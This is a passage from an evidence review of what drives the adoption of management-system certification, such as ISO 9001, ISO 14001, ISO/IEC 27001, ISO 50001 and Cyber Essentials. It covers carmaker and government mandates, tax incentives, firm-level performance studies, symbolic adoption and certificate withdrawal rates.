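Germany has more than 12,000 auditors for ISO 9001, while Ethiopia has fewer than 100. The World Bank treats the shortage as a barrier to adoption, which it surely is for an Ethiopian firm, but the number of auditors also depends on demand. Germany has fewer than four ISO 9001 certificates per auditor, so many of its auditors must also do other work. Training a thousand more auditors in Ethiopia would make certificates cheaper and quicker to get, but would not by itself lead customers to ask for them.

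### Testing the causal claim

Certification may increase trade as well as result from it. An earlier draft of *International Standards and International Trade*, by Joseph Clougherty and Michal Grajek, cites a 2004 study by Moenius that found that standards and trade influence each other. Moenius used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help predict a second series better than the second series' own past values do alone.

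The evidence is inconsistent on which countries benefit from ISO 9000. Clougherty and Grajek's *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, which used data reported by OECD countries for 1995 to 2002, found that certificates increased exports from developing countries and attracted foreign investment to them, but had no effect in developed countries. The final version of *International Standards and International Trade*, by the same researchers, concluded that countries with many certificates, mostly European, benefited most, and that ISO 9000 could act as a trade barrier for the others. Either result complicates the adoption studies. If certificates attract foreign investment, a regression that explains certificates by foreign investment will overstate how much investors drive certification, because some of the effect runs the other way.

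The same difficulty affects the main study of information security. *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*, by Wu, Liu and Niu of China Jiliang University, combines a panel of countries, a panel of Chinese provinces and case studies of two Chinese technology firms. The research was funded by a grant from ISO, which has an interest in a favourable result. Countries with more ISO/IEC 27001 certificates had more digital trade, meaning services delivered across borders online, and the effect was stronger in developing countries than in developed ones. Within China, the effect appeared in the east and west but hardly in the centre.

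Wu and colleagues interpret this correlation as evidence that certificates promote trade. Their case studies suggest that plans to export also lead firms to get certified, because both firms used certification to enter markets where customers often demanded it. Firms that get certified because they have already decided to sell abroad would produce the same correlation. The certificate may still have been necessary for the sale, but giving one to a firm with no export plans would do little for trade.

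Researchers have tried several remedies for these problems, with mixed success.

Guler and colleagues measured every influence a year before the certificates to rule out reverse causation, but a lag helps only if firms do not plan ahead. The researchers report that certification takes from nine months to more than two years, so a supplier may well start before a foreign investor arrives. Trade and investment also change slowly, so last year's figure is often close to next year's.

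**Country effects and past counts.** Including a separate term for each country in a regression removes the influence of anything about the country that stays constant, such as its legal tradition. Guler and colleagues used a version of this method for count data, which removes those influences only imperfectly. Their ordinary regression with country effects is a stricter check, and only the effects of direct trade ties and foreign investment held up in it. Neumayer and Perkins instead included the previous year's count, arguing that it also captures omitted influences that change over time. It captures some of them, but if an energetic standards body raises the count every year, the estimated effect of last year's count will include that body's influence, and the other estimates can be too high or too low.

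Neumayer and Perkins added a term for each year (year effects), which removes the effect of shocks common to the whole world but not of regional ones. When the European Community built its single market, many neighbouring countries that traded heavily with each other faced the same new rules at the same time. Certificate counts in those countries would have risen together even if every firm had ignored firms abroad.

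Clougherty and Grajek used instrumental variables in their later paper. This method requires a variable that affects trade only by changing the number of certificates. It is the best remedy in principle, but such a variable is hard to find for whole countries because most things that spread certificates, such as being close to Europe, also affect trade directly.

None of these methods fully deals with uneven reporting. Country effects correct for a constant undercount but not for a change in who reports. If a certification body that works in several neighbouring countries joins the survey, all of their counts rise at once, and the increase looks like contagion between neighbours. The joint fall in Australia and New Zealand in 2007 would look like a decline spreading from one to the other. Revisions add to the problem. For 2023, Wu and colleagues cite 82,566 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, while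 GlobalSTD's figure, with most Chinese data missing, is 47,291. A panel that includes 2023 could give quite different results depending on which count it uses.

The published results may also be a biased selection. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001*, analysed the research on whether exporting makes firms more likely to adopt the standard, and found "substantial publication bias". Journals prefer clear positive results, so studies that found no effect are less likely to be published. The same incentives apply to the country panels, so their elasticities are probably too high to use directly in a forecast.

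## Mandates by governments and large buyers

Comparing countries rarely shows whether one thing caused another. A rule that takes effect on a known date gives a better test, because researchers can compare the firms it bound with the firms it did not, before and after. Economists call this a natural experiment, and the rules on management standards are rough examples. The number of certificates usually increased after a rule took effect, but often not much faster than elsewhere, and even very powerful buyers got far less than full compliance.

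### Ford, General Motors and ISO 14001

On 21 September 1999 Ford told its suppliers to certify at least one factory to ISO 14001 by the end of 2001, and every factory shipping to Ford by 1 July 2003. Ford also said in its press release (The Auto Channel, 1999) that it had already certified 140 of its own plants. General Motors (GM) announced a similar demand hours later, with a deadline of 31 December 2002. Quality Digest reported estimates that the demands would affect about 5,000 Ford suppliers and at least 5,000 GM suppliers.

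According to NMFRC, an information service for American metal finishers, GM preferred confirmation by an outside auditor but also accepted a signed statement from a company officer. A GM supplier could therefore comply without a certificate, which made GM's demand weaker than the headlines suggested. Ford required the certificate, and suppliers that missed the deadline lost their preferred status, known as Q1.

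*The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) followed 3,152 North American factories that sold directly to carmakers. The table shows the US factories.

| | Certified factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 116 | 4.8% |
| 2001 | 207 | 8.5% |
| 2002 | 499 | 20.5% |
| June 2003 | 672 | 27.4% |

Nearly three quarters of the factories had no certificate just before Ford's final deadline. GM and DaimlerChrysler had made the same demand as Ford. Suppliers to the three companies were slightly more likely to hold certificates than other suppliers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

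That comparison probably understates the effect, because other carmakers were also pressing their suppliers. Toyota required suppliers to its North American factories to have a system that conformed to ISO 14001 by the end of 2003, according to WardsAuto's *Toyota prods suppliers to be green*, and Nissan had a similar deadline. Some suppliers may also have sought certificates to win business from Ford or GM.

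Other industries offer a better comparison. ISO counted 3,553 American ISO 14001 certificates in 2003, up from 1,042 in 2000. Without the suppliers in the study, the number roughly tripled, from 926 to 2,881, while the suppliers' own number grew almost sixfold. If the suppliers' number had grown at the same rate as everyone else's, about 360 of them would have been certified by 2003. The carmakers' demands may therefore account for the other 310 or so certified suppliers, about 13% of the suppliers in the study. The estimate is rough, partly because the supplier count stops in June and the national one in December.

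Delmas and Montiel also found that factories making customised parts, such as seat assemblies, were more likely to get certified than those making paint or raw steel. A factory with machines built for one customer's parts cannot easily sell to anyone else, so it has more to lose by refusing certification. Suppliers founded within the previous six years were also more likely to comply, perhaps because they had no long record to reassure a buyer. Certification alone cost from under $50,000 to over $200,000, and many older suppliers evidently judged that the carmakers would keep buying from them without it.

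Suppliers needed a certificate to be one of Ford's preferred suppliers. Ford's *Environmental Performance* later presented the policy as a complete success, stating that all preferred production suppliers had certificates by 2006. That figure is true by definition.

The demands also did not lead to a lasting spread of certification. The United States had 5,061 ISO 14001 certificates in 2005 and 5,343 in 2024, while the world total grew sixfold. The 2005 figure probably includes some sites as well as certificates, so the comparison understates American growth, but hardly by enough to change the conclusion.

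### QS-9000 and its successor

The same three carmakers had more success with quality standards. In 1994 they published QS-9000, which combined ISO 9000 with their own extra requirements. In Delmas and Montiel's sample, 62% of the factories held it, more than twice the share with ISO 14001. The carmakers had been demanding quality certificates for longer, and had already punished suppliers that failed to get them. They also had more reason to enforce quality requirements, since a supplier's faulty brakes cost them more than its waste water does.

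Even so, QS-9000 accounts for only a small part of the growth in quality certificates. The North American total rose from 4,915 in June 1994 to 48,296 at the end of 2000. A Quality Digest survey found that roughly one in seven certified companies there held an automotive certificate.

The carmakers then replaced QS-9000 with an international standard, ISO/TS 16949. According to Quality Magazine, their joint letter set QS-9000 to expire on 14 December 2006. DaimlerChrysler wanted its suppliers to switch by July 2004. The change was not very demanding. A GM manager quoted by Whitmore and Kalogeridis said the new standard already contained 90% of the old one.

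Certificates to ISO/TS 16949 rose by 70% in 2005, from 10,019 to 17,047. ISO warned that part of the increase came from better reporting, and the French figure, which went from 89 to 854, is a likely example. The American figure was carried over from 2004. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how quickly QS-9000 holders switched to the new standard, and the counts do not show how many gave up certification altogether.

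The replacement of QS-9000 also affected the number of ISO 9001 certificates. About 15% of the QS-9000 holders in Quality Digest's survey did not plan to adopt the 2000 version of ISO 9001, and some companies had told their consultants that they would keep QS-9000 and then move straight to its successor. A mandate for an industry's own standard can therefore reduce the number of certificates for the general standard.

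### Cyber Essentials in British public contracts

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme with five technical controls against common cyber attacks. It is much less demanding than ISO/IEC 27001. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and a certification body checks the answers, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing. Both certificates last one year.

The government launched Cyber Essentials on 5 June 2014 and required it for certain contracts from 1 October, mainly those involving sensitive or personal information. Burton-Jones explains in *Feeling insecure?* that the rule was mandatory for central government and its arm's-length public bodies, and that other public bodies could choose to apply it. The current purchasing guidance, *Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025), also lets a supplier show that it has equivalent controls.

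The business department released monthly figures in BIS's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Certifications* (2015):

| | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec | Jan | Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates issued | 10 | 14 | 18 | 26 | 31 | 47 | 87 | 97 | 75 |

There were 68 certificates in the four months before the rule and 337 in the five months after, but this increase could have happened without the rule. The monthly number was already growing by about 37% a month between June and September. If that growth had continued, there would have been about 373 certificates in the next five months, slightly more than the actual number.

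The numbers do not show that the rule failed, either. The government had announced it before October, so some of the earlier growth may have come from firms preparing for it. The numbers are also so small that a few dozen firms could change the result.

The scheme grew large only over the following decade. The government had counted 7,907 certificates by August 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. In the year to March 2025 alone, certification bodies issued 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates, 19% more than the year before, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. Britain had at most 6,758 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates at the end of 2024, so the cheaper scheme has spread much further.

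It is uncertain how much of this growth comes from the mandate, because the government does not track how many of its suppliers are certified. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed about 600 current and former holders. Of these, 35% first got certified mainly because a contract required it, and another 17% mainly because a customer did. CyberSmart, a security company, reports that only about 29% of applicants for the basic certificate in the year to June 2026 gave an outside requirement as their reason in their applications.

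The two figures measure different things. Pye Tait asked why organisations first joined, but most current applications are renewals, and a firm that joined to win a contract may renew for other reasons. CyberSmart notes that a firm that says it wants to "reassure customers" may be under the same pressure as one that cites a contract. A reasonable estimate is that outside requirements directly explain three to five in ten certificates.

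Certified firms can also pass the requirement on to their suppliers. In Pye Tait's survey, 15% required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials and planned to continue, and another 33% were considering it. But some firms let their certificates lapse even though the government's rule is still in force. CyberSmart puts the latest annual renewal rate at about 85%, the lowest in its series.

### German energy relief and ISO 50001

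Germany offered companies financial incentives to manage their energy use. Its electricity customers paid a surcharge to finance renewable energy, and energy-intensive companies could get a reduction if they had an energy management system that met ISO 50001, according to *National implementation of energy management systems through tax reductions* by DIN, the German standards body. From 2013, manufacturers also had to prove that they used energy efficiently before they could reclaim certain energy and electricity taxes, according to GUTcert's *Certification of energy management systems according to ISO 50001*. GUTcert is a certification body, so it benefits from demand for certification.

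A 2012 European Union directive required large companies to carry out an energy audit by December 2015 and every four years after that. In Germany, a certified ISO 50001 system exempts them from these audits, according to TÜV Saarland's *Energy management systems*.

ISO published the standard only in 2011, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. ISO (2013) reported that certificates grew by 332% in 2012, with particular enthusiasm in Europe and South-East Asia. By 2017 there were around 23,000 certificates worldwide, about a third of them German.

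Comparing countries is more informative. The table shows the ratio of ISO 50001 to ISO 9001 certificates in each country, to adjust for how common certification is there. The counts are GlobalSTD's for 2024.

| | ISO 50001 certificates | Per 100 ISO 9001 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6,524 | 14.2 |
| Britain | 1,473 | 2.9 to 4.5 |
| China | 14,459 | 2.2 |
| Italy | 1,971 | 1.9 |
| United States | 168 | 0.6 |

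The United States had neither the German relief nor the European audit duty, and Germany's rate is about 24 times the American rate. Britain is a fairer comparison because it introduced the same audit duty while in the EU and also accepts ISO 50001 as a way to meet it, but did not tie energy-tax relief to the standard. At the British rate, Germany would have between 1,300 and 2,100 certificates instead of 6,524. Tax relief may therefore have more than tripled the German number, although some of the gap must have other causes, since Germany has more heavy industry and so more firms with large energy bills.

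The main German incentives have since ended or shrunk. The government stopped collecting the renewable surcharge in July 2022, and the tax refund for manufacturers ended after 2023, though energy-intensive companies can still get relief from some smaller electricity levies. The number of certificates fell from roughly 7,700 in 2017 to 6,524 in 2024, as would be expected if firms had kept them only for the money. But the two figures may not be comparable, because the older one may include sites and German certification bodies do not have to upload their data. The 2024 count may also not show the full effect of ending the incentives, because certificates last three years and many of those counted dated from before the change.

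Germany also introduced a new requirement at almost the same time as the incentives ended. According to GUTcert's *FAQ on Energy Management*, the Energy Efficiency Act came into force on 18 November 2023 and obliges large energy users to introduce an energy or environmental management system. EMAS satisfies this requirement, which may partly explain the recent surge in German EMAS sites. Later counts will reflect both the end of the incentives and the new requirement.

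### European product law and Italian public works

In the late 1980s the European Community began to replace detailed product rules with general safety requirements, supported by voluntary standards. From 1990 several of the new laws let manufacturers show conformity through an approved quality system modelled on ISO 9000. The European version of ISO 9000 was a harmonised standard, so manufacturers that followed it were legally presumed to meet the matching part of the law. Manufacturers could usually choose another route, such as having an outside body test their products.

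If these laws had been the main cause of growth, certificates should have spread faster in Europe than elsewhere. ISO counted 4,515 certificates in Europe excluding Britain in January 1993 and 40,016 at the end of 1995, almost nine times as many. Outside Europe, the number rose about sevenfold, from 4,724 to 34,738. But by the end of 2000, the number had grown 35-fold since January 1993 in Europe excluding Britain and 40-fold outside Europe.

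This comparison has a serious flaw, because a Japanese or American firm that exported regulated products to Europe faced the same laws. The industries of certificate holders provide separate evidence. Of the certificates with a known industry in 2000, almost a third belonged to firms in construction, trade, transport, engineering, information technology and other services. Few of these firms made products covered by the European laws, so most must have had other reasons to get certified.

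In a similar case, the Italian presidential decree *D.P.R. 25 gennaio 2000, n. 34* (2000) required contractors to hold a formal qualification for any public works worth more than €150,000. The legal news site Mondaq calls ISO 9001 "fundamental" for this qualification. Italian ISO 9001 certificates more than tripled from 30,367 in 2000 to 98,028 in 2005, while the German number rose by less than a quarter.

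The decree may help to explain why Italy passed the ceiling of 65,400 certificates that Franceschini and colleagues had fitted to its earlier growth. But the number of certificates grew even faster in Spain, where the decree did not apply, rising from 12,576 to 47,445. ISO later raised some of the European figures for 2000, so the growth rates are approximate. The decree's estimated effect would be very large if Italy were compared only with Germany, and zero if it were compared with Spain.

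### Public buyers in Britain, Japan and China

Public purchasing also helped to spread certificates in Britain, Japan and China, but the size of the effect is mostly guesswork without a clear starting date and a count of certificates from before that date.

The British government used quality standards in defence procurement before it tried to extend the idea to civilian industry. The Ministry of Defence assessed its contractors against its own standards, and by January 1984 it had assessed some 900 of them to one such standard, according to Hansard (1984), the parliamentary record. For civilian industry, the government agreed with BSI in November 1982 to encourage public purchasers to follow British Standards "where appropriate" (Hansard, 1982). The trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, had warned Margaret Thatcher in *Government Machinery*, a minute on the policy, that it would work only if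 the government was clearly determined to use standards more itself.

A National Quality Campaign followed in 1983. *The UK Department of Trade and Industry National Quality Campaign* (1989), which drew on department-funded research, concluded that the campaign had been relatively successful in reaching senior managers. Most respondents believed it had made their organisations more aware of quality management, but few chief executives were actively involved. Raising awareness is easier than getting organisations certified, and the published conclusions contain little about whether the campaign led to any certifications.

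Britain had 18,577 ISO 9000 certificates in January 1993, two thirds of the world total. Even if all 900 defence contractors held one, they would account for less than 5% of these, so defence purchasing cannot directly explain Britain's lead, though contractors may have passed the requirement on to their own suppliers. The campaign, the early British standard and pressure from private buyers all occurred in Britain in the same decade, so the counts don't show how much each contributed.

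The British government continued to call BS 5750 voluntary. In 1993, after press reports about the cost to small firms, a minister said there were no plans for an independent evaluation of the standard's costs and benefits (Hansard 1993). A year later the government promised guidance on it for small firms and purchasers. This suggests that many small firms felt their customers gave them little choice about adopting it.

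In Japan, ISMS-AC lists meeting tender conditions among the benefits of certification for information security and IT services, but not for business continuity. Its information security register grew fastest in the year to March 2006, from 852 certified organisations to 1,583. Public tenders may have contributed, but Japan's law on personal data also took full effect in April 2005 and gave firms another reason to improve their security. Agencies set their own tender conditions, so there is no single date before and after which to compare the counts.

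Chinese public buyers often give bidders extra points for certificates. A firm without a certificate can still win if its price or experience is good enough, so the points are an incentive. A points system should encourage firms to collect several certificates, and Chinese firms do seem to. For every 100 ISO 9001 certificates, China has 55 for workplace safety (ISO 45001), compared with 23 in the rest of the world. However, certification bodies that sell audits as a package would produce the same pattern. Points also vary between tenders, so even a careful study of one city might not apply to the next.

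### Requirements, incentives and encouragement

The table lists the cases. The comparison column shows what happened in a group that the measure affected less or not at all.

| Measure | Type | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| QS-9000 | Requirement | 62% of direct suppliers certified | none |
| ISO 14001 for car suppliers | Requirement, weakly enforced | sixfold growth in about three years | threefold in other American industries |
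| Cyber Essentials | Requirement for some contracts | 337 certificates in five months | 373 expected from the earlier trend |
| Italian public works | Requirement for some contracts | threefold growth in five years | nearly fourfold in Spain |
| German energy relief | Incentive | 14 per 100 ISO 9001 certificates | 3 to 5 in Britain |
| European product law | Incentive | ninefold growth in about three years | sevenfold outside Europe |
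| British quality campaign | Encouragement | greater awareness | none |

A firm's expected loss from not complying seems to matter more than whether the rule is called mandatory. The German relief was an incentive, but it probably had one of the largest effects, because a company with high energy costs could see exactly how much money it would lose without the certificate. Ford's suppliers faced a formal requirement but an uncertain penalty, and most had not complied by the deadline.

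Evidence of any effect is weakest for encouragement. The UK government required Cyber Essentials for some contracts and only recommended it to everyone else. Officials and industry representatives told Pye Tait that the scheme is not "widely talked about" outside public contracts. EMAS also stayed small, although it had stronger official support than Cyber Essentials.

The mandates also took effect more slowly than expected from their deadlines. Among American car suppliers, only 91 more factories got certified in 2001, the year of Ford's first deadline, and another 292 in 2002. The start was slow partly because that deadline covered just one factory per supplier. Cyber Essentials took about a decade to reach tens of thousands of certificates a year.

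A simple formula gives the number of certificates that a mandate adds:

added certificates = B × (s₁ − s₀)

Here B is the number of firms bound, s₁ is the share certified after the rule and s₀ is the share that would have been certified anyway. For the American car suppliers, s₁ was 27% and s₀ was perhaps 15%. With those shares, a rule that binds 5,000 firms would add only about 600 certificates in its first few years. Newspaper reports usually give B, such as Ford's 5,000 suppliers, which is much too high to use as a forecast of new certificates.

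The hardest number to estimate is s₀, because governments and large buyers often mandate what is already spreading. This makes sense, because a buyer who demands a rare certificate may find too few bidders and auditors. The number of American ISO 14001 certificates rose from 291 to 636 in 1999, and most of that year had passed before Ford's announcement. In such cases, a before-and-after count overstates the mandate's effect because it includes growth that would have happened without it.

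Other errors make a mandate look weaker than it was. Firms that prepare early raise the "before" count, and firms outside the rule may get certified to win customers who are bound by it. Many rules also accept alternatives to certification, such as GM's signed statement, so a firm can comply without being counted.

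## Studies of single firms, and what a certificate changes

Governments and large buyers can push a firm to get a certificate, but counts of certificates do not show what the firm changes to get it. Researchers have looked for such changes in company accounts, websites and surveys. Certified firms usually do better than similar uncertified ones, though estimates of the gain vary widely. Some evidence also suggests that firms that adopt a standard superficially get little from it except the certificate.

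### Who gets certified

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account of how the quality standard spread. In this account, European firms got certified first and then required the same of their suppliers, including those abroad. Once the standard had reached a new country, firms there that did not export to Europe adopted it too. Corbett tested four conditions that all had to hold for this account to be true, and concluded that part of the diffusion passed from customers to suppliers across borders.

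That part can be large. Javorcik and Sawada's *The ISO 9000 Certification* cites a World Bank survey of Czech companies in which 40% of those with a quality certificate said they got it to become suppliers to multinationals.

Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind (2021), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, searched company websites for mentions of ISO/IEC 27001 instead of asking firms. They downloaded up to 25 pages from each of 912,850 German sites and read the 2,664 that mentioned the standard. Only 792 of the firms behind them had a certificate. About as many referred to a certified partner, usually a cloud provider or data centre, and roughly a quarter sold consulting on the standard.

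Of the certified firms, 43% provided information and communications technology (ICT) services, compared with 4% of all firms. On average, the certified firms had 76 employees, more than three times as many as uncertified firms, and were seven years younger. About 44% of them also held a certificate for quality, environmental or energy management.

As a check, Mirtsch and colleagues looked up the clients of one certification body, TÜV Rheinland, and found that their search would have caught only 44% of them. The search was especially likely to miss large firms, because they often mention their certificates deep inside their websites. The true average size is therefore probably above 76 employees.

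The choice of sample matters even more. A Finnish study with almost the same title, *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (2026), found certificates at 35 of 97 ICT firms, or 36%. The German figures imply a rate of about 1% for ICT service firms, or 2% after allowing for certificates the search missed. The Finnish sample is presumably mostly larger or better-known companies, so its 36% does not indicate the rate for the whole sector.

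### Customer demand and internal motives

*Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 125 certified German firms about why they adopted ISO/IEC 27001 and what effects they noticed. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers for more important motives and stronger effects.

| | ICT firms | Other firms |
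|---|---|---|
| *Motives* | | |
| Preventing incidents | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| Customer demand | 4.37 | 3.29 |
| Legal certainty | 3.81 | 4.04 |
| Certified competitors | 2.83 | 2.41 |
| *Effects* | | |
| Better information security | 4.23 | 4.27 |
| Lower risk of incidents | 3.97 | 4.12 |
| More sales | 3.51 | 2.53 |

Across the whole sample, preventing incidents was the top motive, narrowly ahead of customer demand. Managers may exaggerate the prevention motive, since it sounds better than giving in to a customer. Hardly any firms said they were reacting to a particular incident.

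Firms whose customers insisted on a certificate seem to have been about as likely as other firms to care about preventing incidents. In a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, customer demand was almost unrelated to the prevention motives.

Internal motives also came first in a broader survey. According to CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025*, the 861 respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, while regulation and supplier requirements justified much of the daily use. But the survey covered standards of every kind, most of which do not lead to a certificate.

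### What the count leaves out

A firm may hold several certificates for different units, so there can be more certificates than certified firms. TÜV Rheinland's 261 certified firms held 358 certificates for information security, about 1.4 each.

Many certificates also cover only part of a firm. In the survey by Mirtsch and colleagues, 54 of the 125 firms had certified the whole organisation, and 61 had certified only their IT.

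Certificate counts omit some use of the standard. About 140 firms in the website study claimed to follow ISO/IEC 27001 without holding a certificate, and nearly 800 relied on a certified partner. If a small retailer keeps all its customer data with a certified cloud provider, the provider's certificate may improve the retailer's security more than the retailer's own certificate would. This is less likely for quality management, because a manufacturer cannot as easily hand over responsibility for its whole production process.

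The ISO Survey's German count may also have been too low. The 792 firms equal about 60% of the German certificates in the survey, which implies a total of roughly 1,300. But if the website search caught only 44% of certified firms, Germany had about 1,800. Perhaps the survey, which was voluntary at the time, missed many certificates, or the search worked better for firms that were not TÜV Rheinland's clients.

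### Effects on sales, profits and jobs

Well-run firms are more likely to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison of certified firms with others overstates the certificate's effect. In Slovenia, Javorcik and Sawada found that certified firms typically sold about 45 times as much as other firms. But firms that would get a certificate within the next three years already sold about 18 times as much. When Javorcik and Sawada compared each firm's sales before and after certification, and removed changes common to its industry, the difference shrank to about 32%.

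For their main estimate, Javorcik and Sawada paired each of 234 certified firms with an uncertified one in the same industry and year that looked equally likely to get certified, based on characteristics such as size, exports and profits. They then compared how much each firm grew, which removes any fixed difference between the two. By the third year after certification, the certified firms' sales had grown 45% more and their employment 21% more.

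Certified firms' sales pulled ahead in the year of certification, while their profits took two years to do so and their productivity took three. Javorcik and Sawada suggest that a certificate first improves a firm's reputation and only later its management. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, which is that a single large contract requiring a certificate raised sales at once.

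The result for exports is harder to interpret. Javorcik and Sawada estimate that a certificate raised exports by 142% within a year among firms that already exported. But the certified firms' exports hardly changed, and almost all of the difference came from a collapse in the uncertified firms' exports. Because the paired firms were in the same industry, some of the uncertified ones may have lost orders to certified competitors. In that case, certification moved business between firms, and the industry gained much less than the estimate implies.

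Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, studied 554 listed manufacturers. They compared each with uncertified firms in its industry that were similar in size, return on assets (operating profit as a percentage of assets), or both, two years before its first certification. The table shows how far the certified firms had pulled ahead by the third year after certification, in percentage points.

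| Similar in | Compared with the closest firm | Compared with all close firms |
|---|---|---|
| Return and size | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Return only | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Size only | 5.8 | 2.3 |

All six estimates are statistically significant, but the largest is almost four times the smallest. Corbett and colleagues prefer the estimate in the first row. The firms started with an average return of 15.7%, so a gain of 3.9 points is an improvement of about a quarter. The gain came mainly from lower production costs relative to sales. In many cases, certified firms' returns stayed roughly steady while uncertified firms' returns fell, so Corbett and colleagues conclude that the standard does more to help firms maintain profits than to increase them.

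They also checked whether the certified firms had already been pulling ahead before deciding to apply, and found at most a slight tendency to do so. This makes it less likely that the gain continued an earlier trend. But a new chief executive who improved the factory and also applied for a certificate would produce the same pattern.

The estimates for the third year cover only 147 of the 554 firms. The data end in 1997, so these firms must have got their first certificate by 1994. These early adopters may have gained more than firms that got certified later, when most of their competitors already had a certificate.

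*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified and uncertified firms in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 in California. Like Javorcik and Sawada, Levine and Toffel matched firms by their estimated chance of getting a certificate. The certified firms were far less likely to close. Among the survivors, sales, employment and average pay grew faster at certified firms. The paper also reports a slight fall in injury rates, but none in the total cost of injuries.

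Injury rates are particularly useful evidence because a good reputation alone would not lower them. The difference in closures is less convincing, since a firm that expects to fail is unlikely to start a year-long certification project, and matching on past data can miss such expectations.

The results in the World Bank's summary of 28 studies are more uniform. Of its 48 results on sales, profits, employment, wages, productivity and exports, 41 are positive, four are not statistically significant and three are negative. However, about a third of the studies behind the results on sales and profits did not use an econometric method. The summary also covers many kinds of standards, not only management system standards.

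The World Bank's summary probably leaves out many unfavourable results as well. Corbett and colleagues cite five earlier studies, from Australia, Brazil, the Netherlands and Spain, that found no effect of ISO 9000 on firms' performance. That is more than the total number of non-significant results in the summary.

The financial evidence on information security certificates is mixed. Mirtsch and colleagues review three studies of firms with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Two, with 32 and 25 certified firms, found no significant financial benefit. The third, with 111 American firms, found that share prices rose after firms announced a certificate. A security certificate is mainly meant to prevent losses, and prevented losses do not appear in a company's accounts.

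### Symbolic adoption

Some certified firms may not improve even when the average gain is positive. In the American study, the average gain of about four points could mean that every firm gained four, or that half gained eight and the rest nothing.

Research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, suggests that such differences between firms are real. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), Aravind and Christmann (2011) grouped certified facilities by how thoroughly they had implemented the standard. Those that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones. Only the thorough implementers did better, and certified facilities as a whole did not differ significantly from uncertified ones.

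Olivier Boiral had already described such behaviour in case studies of certified organisations, where employees prepared documents for the auditor while much of the daily work went on as before. Ferron Vilchez therefore treats symbolic adoption as a third option for managers, alongside real adoption and no adoption. Case studies like Boiral's can show how a firm passes an audit without changing much, but not how common this is.

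Firms also choose how thoroughly to implement a standard, which creates the same selection problem as the choice to get certified. A facility with capable managers may maintain its environmental system properly and also pollute less for other reasons. The comparison is therefore good evidence that environmental performance cannot be judged from a certificate alone, but weaker evidence that a careless facility would pollute less if it implemented the standard more thoroughly.

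These findings don't necessarily contradict the favourable results for ISO 9001. Customers notice faulty products and send them back, so even a reluctant manufacturer has a reason to use its quality system. Customers rarely see a supplier's emissions, so a superficial environmental system is easier to keep up. AI management is probably closer to the environmental case, because a buyer usually cannot observe how a developer assessed its risks.

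### Firms that drop their certificates

At China's 2009 withdrawal rate for ISO 9001, roughly 12% a year, about a third of certificate holders would have withdrawn after one three-year certificate cycle and half after five or six years. At that rate, a standard with 100,000 certificates would need 12,000 new ones a year to keep its total steady.

Some withdrawals happen because firms close or merge, rather than because they decide against the standard. Spain's jump in withdrawals that year, for instance, came during a severe recession. Cyber Essentials loses about 15% of its holders a year, so annual losses of 10% to 15% are a reasonable starting assumption. Both figures come from schemes with many small firms, and large AI developers might behave differently.

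There is less evidence on why firms drop their certificates. The certified German firms in the survey complained most about the time that ISO/IEC 27001 took, followed by needing outside consultants and the cost. Firms that found the standard costly, complex and hard to apply also rated its overall benefit lower. Lack of support from top managers was the least common complaint. But these firms had all kept their certificates, and firms that dropped theirs may have had other reasons, such as losing the one customer that had asked for certification.

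New editions of a standard affect both how many firms get certified and how many give up their certificates. Corbett and colleagues expected American firms to rush to get certified in 1998 and 1999, before the tougher 2000 edition of ISO 9001 came out. In such a rush, firms would get certified earlier than they otherwise would have, so growth just before a new edition can exaggerate demand.

The number of certificates can fall after the deadline for moving to a standard's new edition, until late firms catch up, as probably happened with ISO 9001 in 2003. A forecaster should wait at least a year after such a deadline before concluding that a standard is in decline.

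### Outside pressure and changes in practice

If a firm's motive affects how thoroughly it implements a standard, outside pressure to certify may increase the number of certificates faster than the number of thorough implementers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 certified firms implement a standard thoroughly. A large buyer then requires another 1,000 firms to get certified, and 400 of them implement it thoroughly. The number of certificates doubles, but the number of thorough implementers rises by only two thirds.

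The survey by Mirtsch and colleagues supports the first step of this argument. Firms that adopted ISO/IEC 27001 to prevent incidents reported more improvement in security, and firms that wanted legal certainty reported gaining more of it. Corbett and colleagues also cite a survey in which firms with a broader set of motives for ISO 9000 reported better performance. However, the same person usually rates both the motive and the result in such surveys, and someone who championed the project is likely to rate both highly.

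The main evidence for the second step, that thorough implementation matters, is the work of Aravind and Christmann. Corbett and colleagues cite a supporting survey, in which firms that went beyond the requirements of ISO 9000 got more value from the standard.

But the German ratings also contain evidence against the rule. ICT firms reported much stronger customer demand than other firms, yet both groups reported almost the same improvement in information security. Customer pressure evidently did not stop ICT firms from making changes, perhaps because customers who ask for a certificate also ask detailed questions about security. The favourable American results probably also include many firms whose customers required a certificate.

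The evidence for the rule is therefore suggestive at best. A proper test would compare firms certified under a mandate with similar firms that volunteered, and would measure what both did using evidence other than their own answers, such as injury or incident records. None of the research above does this. The evidence justifies forecasting certificates and changes in practice separately, but not discounting certificates issued under a mandate by any fixed percentage.

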